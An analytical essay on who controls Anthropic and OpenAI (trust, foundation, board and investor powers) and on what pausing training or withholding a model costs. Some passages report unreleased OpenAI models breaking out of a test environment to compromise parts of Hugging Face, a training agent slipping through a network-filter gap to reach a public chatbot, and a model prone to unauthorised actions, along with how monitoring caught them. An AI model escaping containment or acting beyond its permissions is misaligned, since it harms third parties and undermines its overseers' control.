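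The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They advise, choose directors, and receive advance notice of some decisions. Before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. An older charter gave the trust five calendar days to respond to a transfer of half the voting power, according to another LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

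Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats needs additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three of the board's seven seats by itself, which is not a majority. Without that approval, the board would have six members and could split three to three. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive broke ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. One of the trust's seats had in fact been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

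### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and built in failsafes from the start, allowing large enough majorities of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early criticism, objected that the details were secret and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust.

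An investor who wanted a faster release could have tried to gather enough shareholders to remove the trust, and that possibility might have made the trustees more careful not to annoy the largest shareholders.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, only the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust now that the company is listed. The founders' 50.1 per cent is not enough on its own. The employees' part comes from the Class E shares, which have no financial value. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares in September as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Suppliers have no part in the procedure.

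If the founders needed the support of only half the employees, a popular chief executive could probably get it during a dispute, but if they needed 85 per cent, about one employee in seven could save the trust by refusing.

Employees may judge a model's dangers better than the trustees, since some employees built it. But they work for the founders, and many own shares that would be worth more if a model sold well. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, most of the staff sided with him.

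### A chief executive who will not release a model

Suppose Dario Amodei decides a new model is too dangerous to release. Investors had expected it to bring in $10 billion a year, and some want a chief executive who will sell it.

Amazon and Google have whatever leverage their contracts give them, but they cannot vote against him. Public shareholders lose any vote on which the founders are united. Even if the founders were divided and the public shareholders won, the general vote would change only three directors.

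Anthropic's board could dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, with four votes out of seven. Before the listing, the three directors outside the trust's control were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, who was elected by the preferred shareholders. If the two Amodeis are still on the board and do not vote for his removal, his opponents need four of the other five directors, including at least three whom the trust chose. Investors cannot replace the trust's directors if they refuse to remove him. So a cautious chief executive is very safe from investors as long as the trust's directors support him.

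Suppose Amodei wants to release the model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carried a *Wall Street Journal* report, described the trust as able to stop the company's decisions, but it can do this only through directors. The trustees would have to persuade their four directors to forbid the release, or remove those who disagreed and appoint others. The founders could then ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

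All this takes time, while a company can release a model in a day. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule that a release decision must go to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board does have a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had appointed both.

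The structure is therefore better at protecting a cautious founder from investors than at protecting the public from an incautious one.

### OpenAI's foundation and its undertakings

OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. In October 2025 the company moved its business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation received a 26 per cent stake and the power to appoint and remove every director of the Group. State AG Report, a newsletter on state attorneys general, describes this power as exclusive.

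The foundation's control therefore doesn't depend on how many shares it owns. Even if OpenAI sold enough new shares to cut the foundation's stake to 10 per cent, the foundation would still choose the whole board.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change because they oversee charities in their states. In return for not objecting, they obtained 20 undertakings from OpenAI. Four of them matter most for safety:

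- When the Group's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
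- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who did not sit on the Group's board.
- OpenAI must notify the Delaware attorney general in advance of significant changes to its governance.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, considers the most important of the 20 to be the limit on what directors may weigh. This limit is stricter than Anthropic's rule. If three more months of testing would cost $3 billion in sales, Anthropic's directors may weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's may not. However, the limit's effect depends heavily on whether OpenAI's directors regard a delay as a safety decision or a commercial one. They might also argue that the $3 billion would pay for work that serves the mission, which would let them consider it.

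The last two items in the list come from Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI seems to have met the requirement for separate directors only shortly before the year ran out. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, already sat on the foundation's board but not the Group's. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's centre for AI standards, to its board and the safety committee. He attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer.

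The OpenAI Foundation also announced that David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, would join both boards. Directors who sit on both boards have to supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies charities, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a financial interest, because its stake is worth more if OpenAI sells more.

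### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier and one of its largest shareholders. When OpenAI restructured, Microsoft announced that it held about 27 per cent of the Group, slightly more than the foundation. Both percentages are probably lower now, because OpenAI has since sold many new shares.

This stake does not let Microsoft appoint or remove any directors. Microsoft had a nonvoting observer on the nonprofit's board for some months after the 2023 crisis, but gave up the seat in July 2024.

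Microsoft's most important rights over OpenAI are contractual. Under the October 2025 agreement, it can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. If OpenAI decided not to release a model, the two companies might disagree about whether the licence covered it, and OpenAI would then need Microsoft's cooperation to keep the model off the market. Anthropic's suppliers resell Claude but have no published right comparable to Microsoft's.

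### The same refusal at OpenAI

If Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, refused to release a model, his refusal would normally stand. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough. The foundation's committee can halt a release but cannot order one.

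Microsoft and the other investors could ask the Group's directors to dismiss Altman, but if the directors refused, the investors could not vote to replace them. Only the foundation could do that, and many of the same people sit on its board. Formally, Altman is therefore about as safe from dismissal by investors as Amodei.

Formal rights to vote and appoint directors may not settle who controls an AI developer. In 2023, OpenAI's board used its clear legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, who could not vote, helped bring him back four days later.

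If Altman wanted to release a model that the safety committee thought dangerous, the committee could stop him directly, whereas Anthropic's trust might have to replace directors first. But the committee would need to know enough to disagree with the company's own assessment, and to act quickly. Christiano's appointment should help, since he can judge test results for himself.

### Developers inside a larger company

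Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have no separate shareholders, and no outside body like the trust or the foundation appoints the directors above them.

Google's managers could replace the head of DeepMind or release a model over his objections. DeepMind tried for years to get a more independent legal structure after Google bought it in 2014, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google's managers answer to its parent company, Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes because their shares carry ten votes each.

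Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta and is its chief executive and chairman. The other shareholders could not replace him if he refused to release a model, and Meta researchers who thought a model dangerous could only resign or try to persuade him not to release it. Elon Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI.

These companies need capital too. In October 2026 Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for its AI expansion, KSL reported. Buyers would get a claim on the profits but very little influence. Founder control therefore limits capital providers' formal power at least as effectively at Meta as at Anthropic, though at Meta it comes without any promise about safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* treats Anthropic's founder share as part of the same pattern.

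### Whether so few people should decide

Seven founders and four trustees choose Anthropic's entire board, and no outsider can vote them out. The founders also helped select the first trustees. Frazier called relying on the trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", though he also thought the founders' involvement might help preserve the mission.

Anthropic argues in its prospectus, quoted by KSL, that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Without the Class F share, hedge funds and asset managers could elect three directors and press for faster growth. Once the share lapses, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so a hostile buyer cannot replace many directors at once. The company has long worried that powerful AI could fall into the wrong hands, and a takeover is one way that could happen.

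This is a good argument against investor control, but it is less convincing as an argument about safety, because the structure protects the founders' judgement whether they want to slow down or speed up. The share classes would not stop founders who had decided that the safest course was to stay ahead of their rivals.

Dual-class shares, which give some owners far more votes than others, have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies listing in the US in 2025 had them, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with such shares outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Investors may therefore have few complaints, but share returns don't measure harm to anyone else.

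Mowshowitz also criticises the trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four current trustees built a career in AI safety, although Anthropic listed that field first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. Christiano, one of the first trustees, now sits on the board of the foundation that controls Anthropic's main rival. In the trust's defence, its main job is to choose directors, and a former central banker may be better at that than a researcher. The lack of safety expertise becomes a problem when the trustees have to judge for themselves whether the directors are wrong about a model. Several trustees also have other demanding jobs, and Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that busy overseers leave more real authority to the people they oversee.

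The rules can change. In October, loops complained that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement, which might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Anthropic says the arrangements for changing the structure are there to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That flexibility is useful if the trustees turn out to be incompetent, but the founders are most likely to want it when the trustees are blocking something.

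OpenAI cannot change its undertakings so easily, because the attorneys general would have to agree. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though it still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. A critic interviewed by Fortune in June expected OpenAI to ask for changes if the structure made it hard to list at a good valuation. Capital providers could then weaken OpenAI's safety rules without voting, by offering less for its shares.

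## What it costs to pause training or hold back a model

A chief executive whom no investor can dismiss still has to pay for the chips. A developer that rents compute by the hour can stop a training run and save the rent. Under a take-or-pay commitment it saves nothing, so slowing down costs more, even if no supplier has asked it to hurry. The cost is roughly

revenue lost − spending avoided − what the freed chips earn in another use

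Suppose a training run uses chips that cost $1 billion a month to rent, and pausing it for three months would lose the developer $4 billion in later sales. If the developer rents by the hour, it saves $3 billion in rent, so the pause costs $1 billion. Under a take-or-pay contract it owes the rent either way, so the pause costs the full $4 billion unless the developer finds other work for the chips.

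Fixed payments are most dangerous for a developer that is short of cash. Imagine one that owes $6 billion a month, earns $3 billion a month and has $10 billion in the bank. It plans to release a model in two months that will double its revenue. If it releases the model on time, it will have $4 billion left and break even from then on. It could spend one more month on testing and still have $1 billion. A two-month delay would bring its losses before release to $12 billion, more than it has in the bank. Its safety team therefore has three months at most, even though no creditor has told the developer to release the model.

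### Three months of Anthropic's payments

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month, whatever it releases. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing. Three months of payments, $17.7 billion, would use 15 per cent of that, and the whole sum would last about 20 months.

This calculation leaves out customer revenue, which a training pause does not stop. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level of $17.0 billion, they would cover almost all of the $17.7 billion. Judging by the operating loss, other costs were about $7.7 billion that quarter, so Anthropic would be about $8.4 billion short over three months. That is 7 per cent of the listing money, and Anthropic would face most of the shortfall even if it kept training. It also had about $132 billion before it listed.

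The monthly average is too low for later years, because the payments rise to about $117 billion a year between late 2027 and the end of 2030. Three months of payments would then total around $29 billion, which Anthropic could cover from sales only if its sales had grown a great deal. A long pause might therefore be harder to afford in 2028 than today.

A pause could also delay funding that depends on growth or deliveries, but less than before the listing. Zinner explains that the shares Google and AMD bought in November count towards money they had already promised. Anthropic now has that $12.5 billion in cash, so a missed target can no longer delay it. Another $10 billion from Google and up to $2.5 billion from AMD still depend on conditions.

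The largest omission is probably the customers a developer loses to its rivals while it waits, which no contract can put a figure on.

### Four ways to slow down

The table compares four choices over three months, using invented sales figures and Anthropic's actual payments. The developer's best released model brings in $3 billion a month. If the developer withdrew it, a third of those sales would move to its older models. A new model would add $1.5 billion a month.

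| Choice | Sales lost during the three months | Sales lost later | Committed payments | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | – | Up to $4.5bn, if the next model arrives three months late | $17.7bn | Idle, unless they can do other work |
| Delay a finished model | $4.5bn | Some customers may not return | $17.7bn | Launch capacity can run older models |
| Keep a model for internal use | $4.5bn | $1.5bn for each further month | $17.7bn | Staff use them |
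| Withdraw a model in service | $6bn | $2bn for each further month | $17.7bn | Can run older models |

A training pause and a delayed release may cost a developer the same amount in sales, but at different times. The developer keeps its current income during a training pause, and it may never lose the full $4.5 billion if its researchers use the time to prepare better for the next run. Most sales lost to a delayed release do not come back, because a business that would have used the model in March does not use it twice as much in June.

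Keeping a model inside the company costs less than the table suggests, because staff can still use it for research. If it speeds up their work, the developer gets part of its value without selling it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some people see a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and sell products for areas such as science and mathematics. This would restore some of the revenue. But an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Outsiders could not misuse such a model, but it could still act on its own. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

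Withdrawing a model does the most harm because customers have built their own software on it. The closest example is the US order of June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from that month, the order left Anthropic's two most powerful models unavailable. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47 per cent in the following quarter, but it might have risen more without the order. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order. A developer that expects to have to withdraw a model could decide that more testing is cheaper.

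### Can inference pay for a pause?

Chips that stop training can serve customers instead, so growing demand for inference should make a training pause cheaper. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts allow a rough test. It spent $9.9 billion on compute. If serving took 27 per cent of that, as in the first half of the year, about $7.2 billion went to everything else. Suppose a three-month pause idles a third of this, or $2.4 billion of compute, and Anthropic finds customers for half of the idle capacity. At the third-quarter rate of about $1.25 of revenue for each additional dollar of compute, Anthropic would bring in $1.5 billion, more than 60 per cent of what it pays for the idle chips. At its first-half average of almost $7 of revenue per dollar of serving cost, it would bring in about $8 billion.

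The cost of a training pause depends mainly on whether customers are waiting for compute, and in September 2026 some were. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its new Astra model was straining its capacity. Rolfes told Morningstar that if Anthropic's data centres are late, it has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive compute. A training pause at such a time would free up the compute the company lacked. Even without new customers, Anthropic could save money by giving up some of its expensive short-term compute.

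Selling inference on idle training chips offsets the cost of a pause least when the pause is short. A subscriber who joins in the first week of a two-week pause still needs chips in the fifth week, when the developer wants them back for training. During a short pause, the developer can use idle chips to relieve temporary overloads, but it can't safely sell long contracts on them. In a long pause it could, but restarting the training run would then mean turning customers away or renting more chips. Inference income might therefore make it easier to start a pause and harder to end one.

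The argument also works much better if one developer pauses than if all of them do. If every developer paused at once, they would all have spare capacity to sell, and token prices would probably fall.

Holding back a model frees far fewer chips than pausing training, but a chip shortage makes it cheaper too. Suppose the new model would earn $3 for each hour of chip time and the old model earns $2. If the developer has customers for every chip either way, holding back the new model costs it $1 an hour. If chips are plentiful, those meant for the new model may stand idle, and the developer loses the full $3. Growth in inference makes both pausing and holding back cheaper while demand for chips exceeds supply. Once supply catches up, developers still owe their minimum payments and have fewer customers for any chips they free.

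No published source reports that OpenAI gave customers the chips it freed in either of its 2026 pauses.

### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI's actions in 2026 are the best evidence of what a developer with large commitments does when its safeguards fail.

| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests |
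| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs under stricter controls |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | ChatGPT and sales to businesses |
| From 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |

The August pause followed the Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. Many jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Safety research therefore does not have to suffer when compute is restricted, if managers choose to protect it.

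Monitoring may use more compute than the pause left idle. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' behaviour takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. At that rate, ten weeks of monitoring use as much compute as leaving the monitored chips idle for two weeks, and monitoring continues for as long as the models run. OpenAI could otherwise use the chips that do the monitoring for customers or research.

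OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released GPT-6 Astra in early September. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. A developer that limits a release this way loses sales only from the customers it excludes, and perhaps from others whose legitimate work the safety checks interrupt.

*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, describes how an OpenAI agent in training escaped its restrictions again on 20 September. The agent was supposed to be looking up information, but it used a gap in the network filters to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. The company paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any inference that used tools. It also decided to abandon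 the affected run, so it lost the compute already used for that run as well as the time.

OpenAI told the public on 23 October that it had resumed training and internal use, but it dates the end of the pause to 1 October (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The two pauses together lasted under four weeks. OpenAI made a large operating loss in 2025, plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute and was preparing to sell shares to the public. So its spending plans and dependence on investors did not prevent it from stopping for a few weeks. They might still have made the pauses shorter than its researchers wanted, but public information doesn't show whether they did.

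Financial motives could also have favoured a pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff, who are hard to replace, had already gone. A company about to go public also has good reason to avoid another embarrassing accident. Freedman expected "market pressures" and the difficulty of checking whether a model is aligned to affect how long these efforts last.

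Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that it did not need one if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. If financial pressure mostly decided whether developers paused, OpenAI should have been the reluctant one, because Anthropic's operations were already generating cash. This comparison is weak evidence, since OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment, whereas Anthropic's had gained internet access by mistake. Anthropic also slowed some work with less publicity. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

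### Making pauses routine

OpenAI has since tried to make stopping more precise. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out protections for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. If OpenAI can stop one job in seconds, it should need to stop all of them less often, which saves most of the cost of a pause.

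In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would be modeled on the safety cases that aviation and nuclear power companies already use, which are documented arguments from evidence, though OpenAI called this an aspiration. Under such a rule, a run would stop unless someone could justify continuing it. A developer that expected regular stops could plan for them by ordering chips a little later or keeping experiments ready to run in the meantime. An unplanned stop, like the one in September, leaves little time for that.

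### The model that missed the bar

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent in completing tasks but also more likely to take unauthorised actions. Sam Altman was due to open OpenAI's annual developer conference the next day, where a new model would have been useful publicity.

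OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so OpenAI probably lost only the extra sales an improved version would have brought over a month or so. Capacity had been short in September, which would have reduced the loss further. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a modest amount of revenue for safety, but not of what it would do with a model its revenue forecasts depended on, especially if no replacement were a few weeks away.

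Government pressure may also explain the caution. According to Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. OpenAI also told the administration in August that it planned to delay Astra, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the company announced the GPT-6.1 decision. A developer that fears a government order may hold back a model even when its investors want it sold.

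### Promises to slow down

Both companies have said they would accept the cost of slowing down, but under different conditions. OpenAI's position is more direct. Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company will "slow or stop the development or deployment of systems we cannot sufficiently safeguard". OpenAI decides when its safeguards are sufficient, so the promise depends on its judgement. The two pauses suggest that it is at least sometimes willing to decide against its own interest.

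Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It was concerned about what would happen if one developer paused and the others carried on. In June it argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making slowing down depend on the whole industry. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company.

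In November Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". This seems to go further than the prospectus, though "may" commits Anthropic to very little. The difference may also reflect the audiences, since prospective shareholders want to hear that safety will cost little, while employees and the public want to hear that the company will pay for it. Neither statement is contractually binding, so Anthropic's behaviour will be better evidence of its willingness to bear the cost than its wording.

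Pausing together would cost developers less than pausing alone, because customers would have no more advanced model to switch to. But each developer would still owe its suppliers the same amount, and the developers with the least cash would want to end the pause first. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might seek a voluntary pause with rival companies, Siddiqui reports, though agreement would be difficult. Lehane goes further and asks for binding national rules, including shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Even if the law required a pause, Anthropic might still have to pay Google and Amazon in full, since the published summaries of its contracts with them mention no exit for a legally required pause.

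### Decisions that outsiders never see

Many people inside these companies doubt that such promises will hold. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates and reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

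These employees know the models far better than outsiders do, so their doubts about the technology deserve considerable weight. Their fears about the executives are predictions. The article does not describe either company releasing a dangerous model because it needed the money, or a supplier or investor asking for a release.

Public evidence is biased towards pauses that happened. OpenAI announced that it had stopped training, but if a manager cut a test from six weeks to four because of the next quarter's bills, probably nobody outside the company would know. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* asks whether anyone would notice if Anthropic used its authority to slow development of its next model. A decision not to use that authority would be even harder to notice.

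Anthropic's cash also makes the evidence hard to interpret. The company has enough to pay for a long pause, so if it keeps training, its fixed payments are probably not forcing it to. It might continue because it thinks its safeguards are good enough, because it fears its rivals, or because it wants its revenue to grow before its larger bills come due in 2028. No developer has yet paused for several months while its sales no longer covered its payments, which would be much better evidence that safety can outweigh financial pressure.

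## Cases in which investors and suppliers affected a developer's decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made difficult decisions while a large supplier or investor wanted a particular result. Court testimony, company filings and reporters' interviews describe several of these cases in enough detail to examine what the supplier or investor wanted, how it could penalize a refusal, what happened, and what else could explain the outcome.

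In the table, "documented influence" means a first-hand account or an official document shows a provider helping to change the outcome. "Plausible influence" means the provider had a motive and the outcome suited it, but the evidence is weak or other causes could explain the outcome. "None shown" means there is no public evidence that the provider changed the developer's decision.

| Case | What was at stake | Rating |
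|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and investors press for Sam Altman's return, 2023 | Who runs OpenAI | Documented influence |
| Microsoft tries out an early GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Whether a safety review comes first | Documented influence |
| SoftBank and others tie funding to a new legal structure, 2024–2025 | OpenAI's legal form | Documented influence |
| Microsoft gives up its exclusive supply rights, 2025–2026 | Where OpenAI gets its compute | Documented influence, which then shrank |
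| Investors and cloud companies react to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2026 | Limits on military use of Claude | None shown |
| Amazon's chief executive raises security concerns, 2026 | Who may use Anthropic's newest models | Plausible influence |
| Elon Musk says SpaceX may take back its chips, 2026 | How Claude behaves | None shown |

### OpenAI dismisses its chief executive and takes him back

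On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. California Insider reports that board members cited a "consistent pattern of lying" and concerns about safety protocols. A law firm that investigated for the next board attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and found no dispute over product safety or the pace of development. The case therefore concerns who ran OpenAI rather than any one model, but the person who runs OpenAI usually decides which models it releases.

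Microsoft had no vote and no board seat, and it heard about the dismissal only minutes before the public did. It had funded OpenAI with $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. He said that after the dismissal he wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers and to hire Altman and Brockman before they could start their own company or join Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reports. Within 24 hours Microsoft had a plan to take in OpenAI's executives and much of its staff, according to American Bazaar.

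Microsoft supplied OpenAI's compute and had a licence to its models. Semafor reported at the time that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its $10 billion investment and that a large part of the investment took the form of cloud computing. During the crisis, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher, "We are below them, above them, around them."

Microsoft's most effective action was to offer jobs. On 20 November Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them, and wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone. The offer meant that a researcher who resigned in protest would lose much less than she otherwise would have, which was her salary and perhaps a fortune in shares, so the directors had to take the threat seriously. They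 could still legally refuse, but they would have been left in charge of a company with very few employees.

The directors agreed within two days to take Altman back, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

Employees also had reasons to want Altman back. Many were loyal to him, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale probably would not have gone ahead if the company had collapsed. The directors also explained their decision badly. Nadella testified that they never gave him a clear reason for it, and he called the episode "amateur city".

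The staff might have won without Microsoft, since other investors would surely have backed a new company under Altman. But such a company would have needed a huge amount of compute immediately, which Microsoft already had. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's role was indirect but critical.

Both witnesses had an interest in how they described these events. Toner was explaining a decision that failed, and Nadella's company, Microsoft, was a defendant in a case about whether it had helped turn a charity into a business (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Nadella said he had wanted to help the directors "get control of their own employees", but the offer to hire all of those employees had the opposite effect.

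### Microsoft tries out GPT-4 before the safety review

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In June 2024 *The New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval. Kokotajlo understood that the test included GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

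Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

According to Keach Hagey's account in *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's independent directors learned about it by accident, when an employee stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. The episode was one of several that damaged the directors' trust in Altman before they dismissed him.

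Microsoft presumably wanted to improve Bing quickly and find out how real users reacted. It did not need to pressure anyone at OpenAI, because it already had the model. Public accounts do not show whether anyone at OpenAI agreed to the test, or whether Microsoft's staff skipped the review deliberately or overlooked a new procedure. Either way, some members of the public used the model before the people responsible had reviewed it.

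The test was small, and nobody has reported serious harm from it. It matters more as an example of how a supplier can affect a release without persuading the developer. OpenAI still has this problem, because Microsoft's licence to its models runs until 2032.

### SoftBank's condition on OpenAI's legal structure

Since 2019, OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. Anything beyond the cap would go to the charity that controlled the company. Investors putting in billions wanted ordinary shares with no cap, and they began to write that demand into their funding terms.

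In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not change its structure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion. SoftBank told its shareholders that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. That possible $20 billion reduction was about one and a half times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

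In December 2024, OpenAI wrote that at this scale investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because the developer itself gave investors' wishes as its reason for the change.

This does not mean that the investors got control. Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the charity would have kept a large shareholding but lost its power over the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI decided that the charity would keep that power. SoftBank still invested, and made its final payment in December 2025, two months after OpenAI completed a restructuring under which the charity appoints the whole board. SoftBank seems to have cared much more about the shares than about who appointed the directors.

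OpenAI's managers had their own reasons to want the change. They had planned it before the SoftBank deal, and it made a stock market listing much easier. SoftBank's condition probably mattered most for timing, because it set a deadline for a plan that could otherwise have been delayed for years.

That deadline also helped the attorneys general, because OpenAI needed them to agree by the end of the year not to object. They used this leverage to obtain the safety undertakings that now bind OpenAI's directors. The investors' demand for ordinary shares therefore led indirectly to stricter safety rules, though no investor seems to have asked for them.

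### OpenAI loosens Microsoft's hold on its compute

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. It wanted its investment to bring customers to its Azure cloud, and OpenAI paid some of the money back to Microsoft for compute. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that such partnerships required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. It also found that exclusivity terms could make it harder for a developer to change clouds or use several at once.

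By 2024 OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft was willing to build for it. Microsoft loosened its rights in stages:

- In January 2025 it replaced exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined to match an offer.
- In October 2025 it gave up the right of first refusal as part of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud within a week.
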